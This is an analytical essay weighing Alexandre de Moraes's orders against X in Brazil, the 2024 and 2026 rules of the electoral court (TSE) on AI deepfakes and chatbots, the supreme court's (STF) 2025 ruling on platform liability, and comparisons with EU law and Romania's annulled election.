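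The comparison works only if the block resembles such an order, with a stated reason, a time limit and a chance to contest it. Jost and Brito Cruz of InternetLab, a Brazilian research center, support the measures against X but criticize Moraes for suspending profiles indefinitely as a precaution and in secret. An indefinite block imposed before any trial can last longer than a sentence would. The objection is more serious when the account belongs to an elected politician, because the block also harms voters. The accounts X refused to block included a federal senator's, according to Verfassungsblog's *Story of a Death Foretold* (2024), by Lucas Conceição and Mariana Avelar.

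Blocking an account is defensible if the owner uses it for threats or incitement, the block is temporary, and the owner knows the reasons for it. Some of Moraes's orders may meet these conditions, but the secrecy of the orders prevents anyone from saying how many do.

### The suspension of X

In April 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of X, publicly challenged orders to block accounts. On August 7, Moraes ordered X to block seven more, whose owners were allegedly intimidating a federal officer. According to Jost and Brito Cruz, the intimidation had led to threats offline. X refused, and the fines rose to $26,000 a day. Moraes then fined X's legal representative in Brazil and ordered the representative's arrest, and Musk closed the company's Brazilian operations. On August 28, in a post on X, Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative. Musk replied with an AI-generated picture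 of toilet paper bearing Moraes's name.

On August 30 Moraes ordered a nationwide block of X, which had about 24 million users in Brazil. Bloomberg (2024) reported that all five justices on the panel upheld the order on September 2. Moraes lifted the suspension on October 8, after X had appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid R$28.6 million in fines.

Jost and Brito Cruz argue that only suspending X could have enforced the orders, and that a company free to choose which orders to obey puts all of them at risk. Fines alone had failed. The suspension was also reversible and ended once X complied. These are good reasons, but the legal basis was less secure than they suggest. Moraes relied on articles 11 and 12 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. As Conceição and Avelar point out, another justice, Rosa Weber, had argued that the suspensions in article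 12 apply only to a company's handling of personal data. The STF had not yet finished that case when it blocked X. The harm was also large, since millions of people lost a service because of a dispute over a small number of accounts.

Moraes also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of X's fines, treating the two companies as a single economic group. Jost and Brito Cruz call the freeze controversial but think Starlink's later refusal to block X supports treating them as one group. That refusal is weak evidence, however, because Starlink refused in protest against the freeze. The freeze did allow the authorities to take R$18.35 million from the two companies in September. But Starlink had its own business and customers, and it had not disobeyed any order when Moraes froze its accounts.

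The VPN measures are the hardest part of the orders to defend. Techdirt's *Brazil Bans ExTwitter In Battle With Musk* recounts that Moraes first told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, then suspended that instruction a few hours later. He kept a fine of R$50,000 a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. Reason Foundation's *How Brazil’s X ban signals growing control over online free speech* notes that this was more than the average Brazilian earned in a year. The Brazilian Bar Association asked the STF to overturn the fine, and Oxford Analytica doubted that the authorities could identify the users. Companies' duty to obey local courts cannot justify the fine, because the people who wanted to read X were not parties to the case and had broken no earlier order.

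### The exchange with The Economist

In April 2025 The Economist published its profile of Moraes and an editorial, *Brazil's Supreme Court is on trial* (2025), which argued that Brazil's judges had too much power. Barroso, then the STF's president, replied within days in *STF Nota à revista The Economist* (2025), contesting the editorial on seven main points.

- On public confidence, the magazine reported that only 12 percent of Brazilians thought the STF was doing a good or great job, down from 31 percent in 2022. Barroso cited a Datafolha poll in which 24 percent trusted the court a lot and 35 percent a little. The polls asked different questions, and both results can be true.

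- The magazine criticized decisions by single justices. Barroso answered that the others had later confirmed them. The English version of his reply credits the "full bench", while the Portuguese mentions only the other judges. In the case of X, the confirmation came from five of the eleven justices, including Moraes.

- Barroso wrote that the STF suspended X because it had withdrawn its legal representatives, "not because of any content", and restored access once it had one again. This is misleading. Jost and Brito Cruz identify the refusal to block accounts as the core of the conflict. The press reported X's new representative on September 20, but the block lasted until October 8.

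- Against the complaint that account owners often received no explanation, Barroso said that every removal order was properly reasoned and concerned crime, incitement or preparations for a coup. Reasons in a sealed file do not help a user who cannot read them. The order against Crusoé is also a counterexample to "every".

- The magazine claimed that the court's president had boasted in 2023 of having "defeated Bolsonaro". Barroso denied that he had ever said this of the court, and said the voters had done it.

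- The magazine wanted all eleven justices to try Bolsonaro, partly because the panel included Lula's former lawyer and his former justice minister. Barroso replied that the court's rules send such trials to a panel and that a change would be the real exception. He was right about the rule, but the magazine was asking for more than the rule required.

- To the charge that Moraes had a conflict of interest, Barroso gave the defenders' usual answer about defendants disqualifying their own judges, and added that Bolsonaro had attacked nearly all the justices.

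Barroso also complained that the article was closer to the story told by the coup's supporters than to the facts. This was unfair, because the editorial called the charges against Bolsonaro grave, acknowledged that the court was acting legally, and supported a conviction if the evidence justified one.

### US sanctions and the sovereignty argument

The United States turned the dispute into a diplomatic one in July 2025. President Donald Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. On July 30, the Treasury blocked any property Moraes had under US jurisdiction, according to a notice from its sanctions office, OFAC (2025). It acted under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law for punishing serious human rights abusers and corrupt officials abroad. The administration accused Moraes of authorizing arbitrary pretrial detentions and suppressing free expression, according to AP's *US removes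 Brazilian Supreme Court justice his wife from sanctions list* (2025). In September it also sanctioned his wife, Viviane Barci de Moraes, Laboissière (2025) reported.

Representative Jim McGovern, a co-author of the act, told the secretaries of state and the treasury that sanctioning Moraes went against the law's purpose and weakened it (McGovern, 2025).

The Treasury removed Moraes, his wife and the family's Lex Institute from the sanctions list on December 12, 2025, while the two governments were repairing relations. Sanches (2026), in *Autoridades dos EUA veem nova sanção a ministros do STF*, reports that the State Department cited new foreign policy priorities for the removal, and that the Treasury still considered its original case valid. Diário do Nordeste's *Washington avalia novas medidas restritivas contra Alexandre de Moraes, diz jornal* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the US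 government was discussing new sanctions, this time over his decisions against journalists' sources. InfoMoney's *Governo Trump diz apoiar eleição livre no Brasil* (2026) reported that in October the State Department defended sanctions on him in a letter to a Democratic member of Congress and accused him of "grave human rights violations".

Moraes's defenders reply that Brazil's courts apply Brazilian law and that no foreign government or company may overrule them. Barroso defended the court in these terms after the tariff threat, and the University of São Paulo's law faculty, where Moraes is a professor, passed a motion of solidarity with him. The argument is convincing against the sanctions, because a foreign government may criticize a judge, but when it punishes him over a pending trial, it is trying to influence the verdict.

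Foreign academics had made a broader version of the argument a year earlier. On September 17, 2024, more than 50 scholars and writers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu, Thomas Piketty and Mariana Mazzucato, published the open letter *Contra o Ataque das Big Techs à Soberania Digital* (2024). They described Brazil's dispute with Musk as the main front in a global conflict between technology companies and democratic states. They called on the companies to stop sabotaging Brazil's plans for its own AI, data and cloud services, and on the United Nations to support the country.

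The letter is weak as a defense of Moraes's orders. It does not mention the sealed proceedings, the Starlink freeze or the VPN fines. It links the blocked accounts to the January 8 attacks, although the August 7 order that led to the suspension concerned the intimidation of an officer. Other academics responded with a counter-letter. Bet On It's *Against Censorship and Its Academic Supporters*, which promoted the counter-letter, argued that free speech exists to protect individuals *against* the sovereignty of governments. Sovereignty settles whether Brazil or the United States decides what Brazilian law permits, but not whether a Brazilian court has respected a Brazilian user's rights. The sovereignty argument also fits badly with the wider block of 2020, if Moraes meant to control what people in other countries could read.

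### Supporters who want a statute

Several people who defend the court's action against X also want Congress to take over platform regulation. Conceição and Avelar accept that extreme measures may have been necessary in this case but don't want it to serve as a model. They want legislation that addresses platform design and draws on technical expertise, rather than judges ruling on one account after another. Meyer and Bustamante also see the lack of platform regulation as a problem, and warn that the STF damages its legitimacy by relying on individual justices.

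A statute could fix much of what critics object to. It could limit how long account blocks last, require that users be told the reasons for them, let platforms appeal, and bar judges from reviewing their own orders. Someone would still have to use discretion in deciding which claims are false or out of context, but Congress would have set the limits, and voters could hold it responsible for them.

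Congress had the chance to write new rules for platforms. Legislators had been debating Bill 2630, known as the Fake News Bill, since 2020, and the technology companies campaigned against it. In April 2024 the speaker of the lower house effectively ended the bill by assigning a working group to start again. The following year the STF rewrote the rules on platform liability itself.

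## AI election rules, platform liability and the comparison with the European Union

The TSE had written its own liability rules for campaigns before the STF changed the general ones. On February 27, 2024, near the end of Moraes's presidency of the court, it approved twelve resolutions for that October's municipal elections. It had held public hearings in January, according to *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note from IDP, a law school in Brasília. One of the twelve resolutions dealt with artificial intelligence in campaign advertising.

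### What the TSE's rules require

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) bans deepfakes, which it defines as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies whether the deepfake harms or helps a candidate, and even if the person depicted has authorized it. A separate clause forbids fabricated or manipulated content that spreads claims known to be untrue or taken out of context and could undermine the fairness of the race or the electoral process. Breaking either rule counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and offenders lose their candidacy or, if already elected, their office.

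Campaigns may use other synthetic content if they label it and name the technology. The notice goes at the start of an audio clip, in a watermark on an image, and on every page of a leaflet. Retouching, logos and the usual montages of a candidate with supporters need no label. Campaigns may also use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters under the same disclosure rule, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

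Platforms that carry political content must take steps against false claims that threaten the electoral process, and in election years they must assess their effect on that process. They must act once they detect such a claim or a user reports one, without waiting for a judge. During the election period, they are jointly liable if they fail to immediately remove certain material, including attacks on the democratic order, hate speech and unlabeled AI content.

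Cármen Lúcia drafted the resolution, including its deepfake ban, as rapporteur. Moraes presided over the court that adopted it and had one of seven votes. He also influenced the text, since its language about facts "gravely out of context" comes from the October 2022 resolution, which he had defended.

He had even less to do with the rules for 2026. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) passed unanimously on March 2, with Cármen Lúcia presiding and Kassio Nunes Marques as rapporteur. Nunes Marques became president of the court in May, as Oliveira (2026), in *De perfil discreto, Nunes Marques assume o TSE*, reported, with André Mendonça as his deputy. Bolsonaro had appointed both men to the STF, and Correio Braziliense (2026) associated them with a more restrained electoral court. They kept the 2024 rules and added to them:

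- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or promote new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- AI services may not rank candidates or recommend a vote, even when the user asks, and may not make sexual images of candidates.
- If the plaintiff would find it too hard to prove manipulation, a judge may shift the burden of proof. The person responsible for the content must then show how they used AI and that the information is true.
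- Platforms are liable for copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered down, once they know of the decision.

The 2026 resolution also requires judges who suspend a profile to state how long the suspension will last. This addresses one of the main criticisms of Moraes's account blocks, although the requirement applies to electoral judges and not to the STF's criminal inquiries.

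In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), who work for three civil society groups, welcome the chatbot rule, noting that 9.7 percent of Brazilians already used chatbots as a source of information. They are more worried about the burden of proof, because a campaign could accuse a rival of faking an authentic recording, and the rival might have no record to prove that nobody used AI.

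### The defense of the rules

Supporters first argue that a forged video on the eve of an election can reach millions of people in minutes, while court orders and denials take longer, and that the damage is often irreversible (interview in Correio Braziliense, 2026). Coutinho (2026) reports in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* that TSE justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques defends preventive measures against deepfakes. Boselli and colleagues describe a 2025 case in Buenos Aires in which, hours before a local election, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn.

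This argument strongly supports the 72-hour window and a ban on deceptive deepfakes, but only weakly supports banning labeled content months earlier, when there is time to reply. A ban also doesn't speed up removal if the forger is anonymous and has no candidacy to lose.

The second premise, that Congress had not legislated, is false for platform liability. The Marco Civil, and later the elections law, made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. Brazil did lack a general law on AI or social networks in 2024, as Itabira Online noted, and the TSE could not reasonably wait for one. A justice quoted in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) argued that the court's delegated power allowed it to respond faster than ordinary legislation could.

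The third premise, that the TSE has the power to make such rules, is partly right. Article 57-J of the elections law requires the court to regulate online campaigning according to the technology available at each election. Article 105 lets the court issue instructions until March 5 of an election year, but the court may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain. Nunes Marques replaced those limits with an ellipsis when he quoted article 105 in his opinion on the 2026 rules.

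Defenders can answer that the law already punishes abuse of power with loss of office, so the penalty isn't new. But treating every deepfake as abuse is new, whereas the statute requires weighing how grave the circumstances were. A narrower companion resolution from the TSE (2026) treats unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media in every case, but as abuse of power only if the circumstances justify it.

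Finally, supporters say that the penalties deter abuse. The justice quoted by the TSE also warned that politicians would lose their seats for abuses, which gives candidates an obvious reason to be careful. But severe penalties and vague duties can also discourage lawful activity. According to Itabira Online, Google announced in April 2024 that it would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil because of the resolution. That probably hurt little-known candidates more than famous ones.

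### Moraes's own version

On June 28, 2024, shortly after leaving the TSE presidency, Moraes (2024) spoke at a legal forum in Lisbon. He described social networks as an "atomic bomb" of communication in the hands of a "new extremist digital populism". He called for "minimalist" regulation that would require transparent algorithms and the removal of a few objectively defined kinds of content. He said nobody wanted to define what was true and what was fake news.

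Moraes compared a platform to a warehouse owner, who is not responsible if he doesn't know that his tenant makes cocaine there, but is responsible if he finds out and raises the rent by 10 percent. He also recalled asking technology companies how they handle child sexual abuse material. They told him that they removed 93 percent of it before it got a single like, and he asked why they couldn't do the same with Nazi, racist and antidemocratic messages.

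The warehouse comparison is persuasive for paid promotion, where the company knows its customer and earns money from the post. The comparison with child abuse images is weaker, because those are illegal wherever they appear, while the same sentence about closing the STF may be incitement, reporting or a joke. The speech also doesn't match the TSE's rules, which he cited as an example of what he wanted. They require platforms to act against facts "known to be untrue", so someone has to decide which facts are untrue.

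In Lisbon, Moraes did not mention deepfakes and brought up AI only as a tool for removing content. His defense is about the power of platforms, so the case for the AI rules has to come from others.

Moraes gave a similar speech in São Paulo in August 2026. Gazeta do Povo's *O novo ataque de Moraes à liberdade de expressão na internet* (2026) replied that he was authoritarian and paternalistic because he assumed that citizens cannot tell truth from falsehood. The newspaper conceded that many influencers know little about their subjects. It also recalled that Moraes and two TSE colleagues had accepted the concept of "informational disorder" in October 2022, and argued that this let the court censor statements the court itself admitted were true. The ban on facts "out of context" raises the same problem of censoring true statements.

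### A candidate's own avatar

A candidate who has lost her voice to illness might use AI to recreate it, label every video and have the voice speak only her own words. This would deceive nobody about who is speaking or what she thinks, so there would be nothing to correct. Read literally, the 2024 resolution would still ban the videos even though she authorized them, and she could lose the election as a result.

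Loss of office is far out of proportion to the harm, although there are reasons for a strict rule. Platforms can't easily check consent, labels disappear when people copy a video, and a flat ban is simpler to enforce in a short campaign. These reasons might justify a small fine or an order to restore the label.

The TSE faced a similar question in 2026. At the convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president, his party showed an AI reproduction of his father endorsing him. The justices discussed deepfakes behind closed doors on August 18 (Richter, 2026, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*). On September 1 they voted four to three to reject an urgent request that the federation led by Lula's party had filed against the video. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), the court held that a deepfake must be realistic enough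 to pass for a real recording and, by five votes to two, that the ban covers only electoral advertising. Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira formed the majority of four. Toffoli is a Lula appointee, so the justices did not simply vote according to who had appointed them.

The ruling permits cartoons and obvious parodies, which the literal text had covered. It doesn't help the candidate who has lost her voice, because her recreated voice would be realistic and her videos would be advertising. The ruling came about a month before the first round. Boselli and colleagues had pointed out in March that electoral courts still disagreed about whether a deepfake had to look authentic. Candidates had therefore risked losing office for two and a half years under a ban with no settled definition of its central term.

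### What the counts show

Observatório Lupa, a fact-checking agency, found that false content made with AI rose by 308 percent from 2024 to 2025, the first full year after the ban, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). A research center at IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil identified 403 court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with decisions up 356 percent in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the September ruling stood to affect more than 50 cases, including some over simulated endorsements and invented polls.

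These numbers rule out the claim that the ban made deepfakes rare, but they otherwise offer little evidence for its supporters or critics. Fact-checkers choose which rumors to examine. Court decisions increase when there are more deepfakes, but also when parties sue more often, and they include complaints that judges reject. The years are also hard to compare, because Brazil had municipal elections in 2024, none in 2025 and a presidential race in 2026, while the tools kept getting better and cheaper. Neither count shows how many deepfakes campaigns decided not to make. To measure deterrence, researchers would need a comparable election without the ban, but the ban applies nationwide.

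### The STF rewrites platform liability

Under article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform generally had to pay damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. On June 26, 2025, the STF held by eight votes to three that the article was partly unconstitutional because it protected users' rights too little. Toffoli and Luiz Fux, the rapporteurs of the two cases, were in the majority with Barroso, Moraes, Cármen Lúcia, Gilmar Mendes, Flávio Dino and Cristiano Zanin. Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented.

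Until Congress passes a new law, a platform can be liable for most unlawful content if it ignores a user's notice. Defamation and other offenses against honor still require a court order, which gives some protection to criticism of politicians. For paid promotion and bot networks, the court presumes the platform is liable unless it shows that it acted diligently, a rule close to Moraes's warehouse analogy. Platforms also have a duty of care against the gravest content, such as incitement to a coup, terrorism and child sexual abuse, but they are liable for systemic failure, not for a single missed post.

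The ruling leaves electoral law and the TSE's resolutions in place, so campaigns are subject to separate and often stricter rules. Nunes Marques dissented, voting to keep the court-order requirement, but the following March he was the rapporteur of a TSE resolution that widened the exceptions to it.

The STF wrote a detailed replacement for article 19 itself, when it could have struck the article down and left the replacement to legislators. Supporters can say that the article dated from 2014 and that Congress had let reform die, but neither point required the court to write the new rules. Companies will have an incentive to remove lawful posts when they receive a complaint, because keeping them up is now riskier.

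### Does Brazil do what Europe does?

In Lisbon, Moraes cited two laws that he said the European Union had approved the year before. He may have meant the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out the duties of online platforms, and its companion law on digital markets, both of which date from 2022. His supporters often argue more broadly that Brazil's demands on platforms match what Europe already requires.

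Much of the content of the Brazilian and European rules is similar. Under the DSA, a platform that learns of illegal content must act quickly or lose its protection from liability, so the STF's notice rule is close to the European one. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, much as the TSE does. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter duties for satire and art. The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, require labels and restrict targeting. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, as Google had in Brazil.

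| Rule | Who made it | Who gives orders | Deadline | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSE AI rules | Electoral judges | Electoral judges | Immediate removal; court orders can set less than 24 hours | Higher electoral courts, then the STF on constitutional points | Loss of candidacy or office; liability for platforms |
| STF liability ruling | STF justices | Courts; users can send notices | No fixed number of hours | Platform review, then courts | Damages |
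| DSA | European Parliament and Council | National courts and authorities; the Commission supervises the largest platforms | Prompt action after notice | Platform complaint, outside dispute body, courts | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, deepfake labels | European Parliament and Council | National authorities | Disclosure by first exposure | National courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
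| EU political advertising rules | European Parliament and Council | National authorities | Label when the ad appears | National courts | Up to 6% of turnover or budget |

Critics reply that Brazil differs from Europe in who makes and enforces the rules. Elected legislators and governments made the European rules, and regulators mostly apply them, subject to review by courts that did not write them. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, writes its own rules, enforces them and hears the cases. Europe doesn't separate these roles completely, since the European Commission both investigates and fines the largest platforms, and some countries let an administrative authority order a removal without a judge. Brazil can claim to offer more protection on that last point.

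The European rules also differ in substance. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, so it does not itself make false statements illegal, and it prohibits any general duty to monitor users. The AI Act would allow a candidate's labeled avatar, which the TSE's text forbids. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for problems with paid checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for refusing to block accounts. A European court can suspend a platform, but only as a last resort, for four weeks at a time, when a persistent infringement causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

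Supporters would do better to cite a 2018 French law, which resembles the TSE's system more than anything in the DSA does. It lets a judge rule within 48 hours on false claims spread online in the three months before a national election. But the French parliament passed the law, and the claims must be manifestly false and spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The TSE's rules do not require scale or automation.

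### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the difficult case for anyone who presents Europe as the moderate alternative. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court validated the result on December 2. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that described coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. On December 6 the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative, after voting in the runoff had already begun abroad.

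Brazil's courts have never done anything so drastic to a presidential election. Supporters of Moraes can argue that early orders against accounts are much milder than canceling millions of votes, and that Europe's regulators acted too slowly to help. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the election only on December 17, after the election had been annulled. Both points are fair, although nobody knows whether orders like Moraes's would have stopped the TikTok campaign, or how many votes the campaign changed.

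Yet the Romanian court's methods drew criticism within Europe, for reasons also raised in Brazil. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, concluded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances. It added that they should set out the violations and evidence precisely, and not rely on classified intelligence alone. Brazilian defenders of Moraes who cite Romania as a precedent have to accept these standards too, and his sealed orders would be hard to reconcile with them.

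Losing candidates can also demand annulment. The nationalist George Simion asked for it after he lost Romania's repeat election in May 2025, and the court refused. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reported that Flávio Bolsonaro called for the annulment of the election he had just lost in October 2026.
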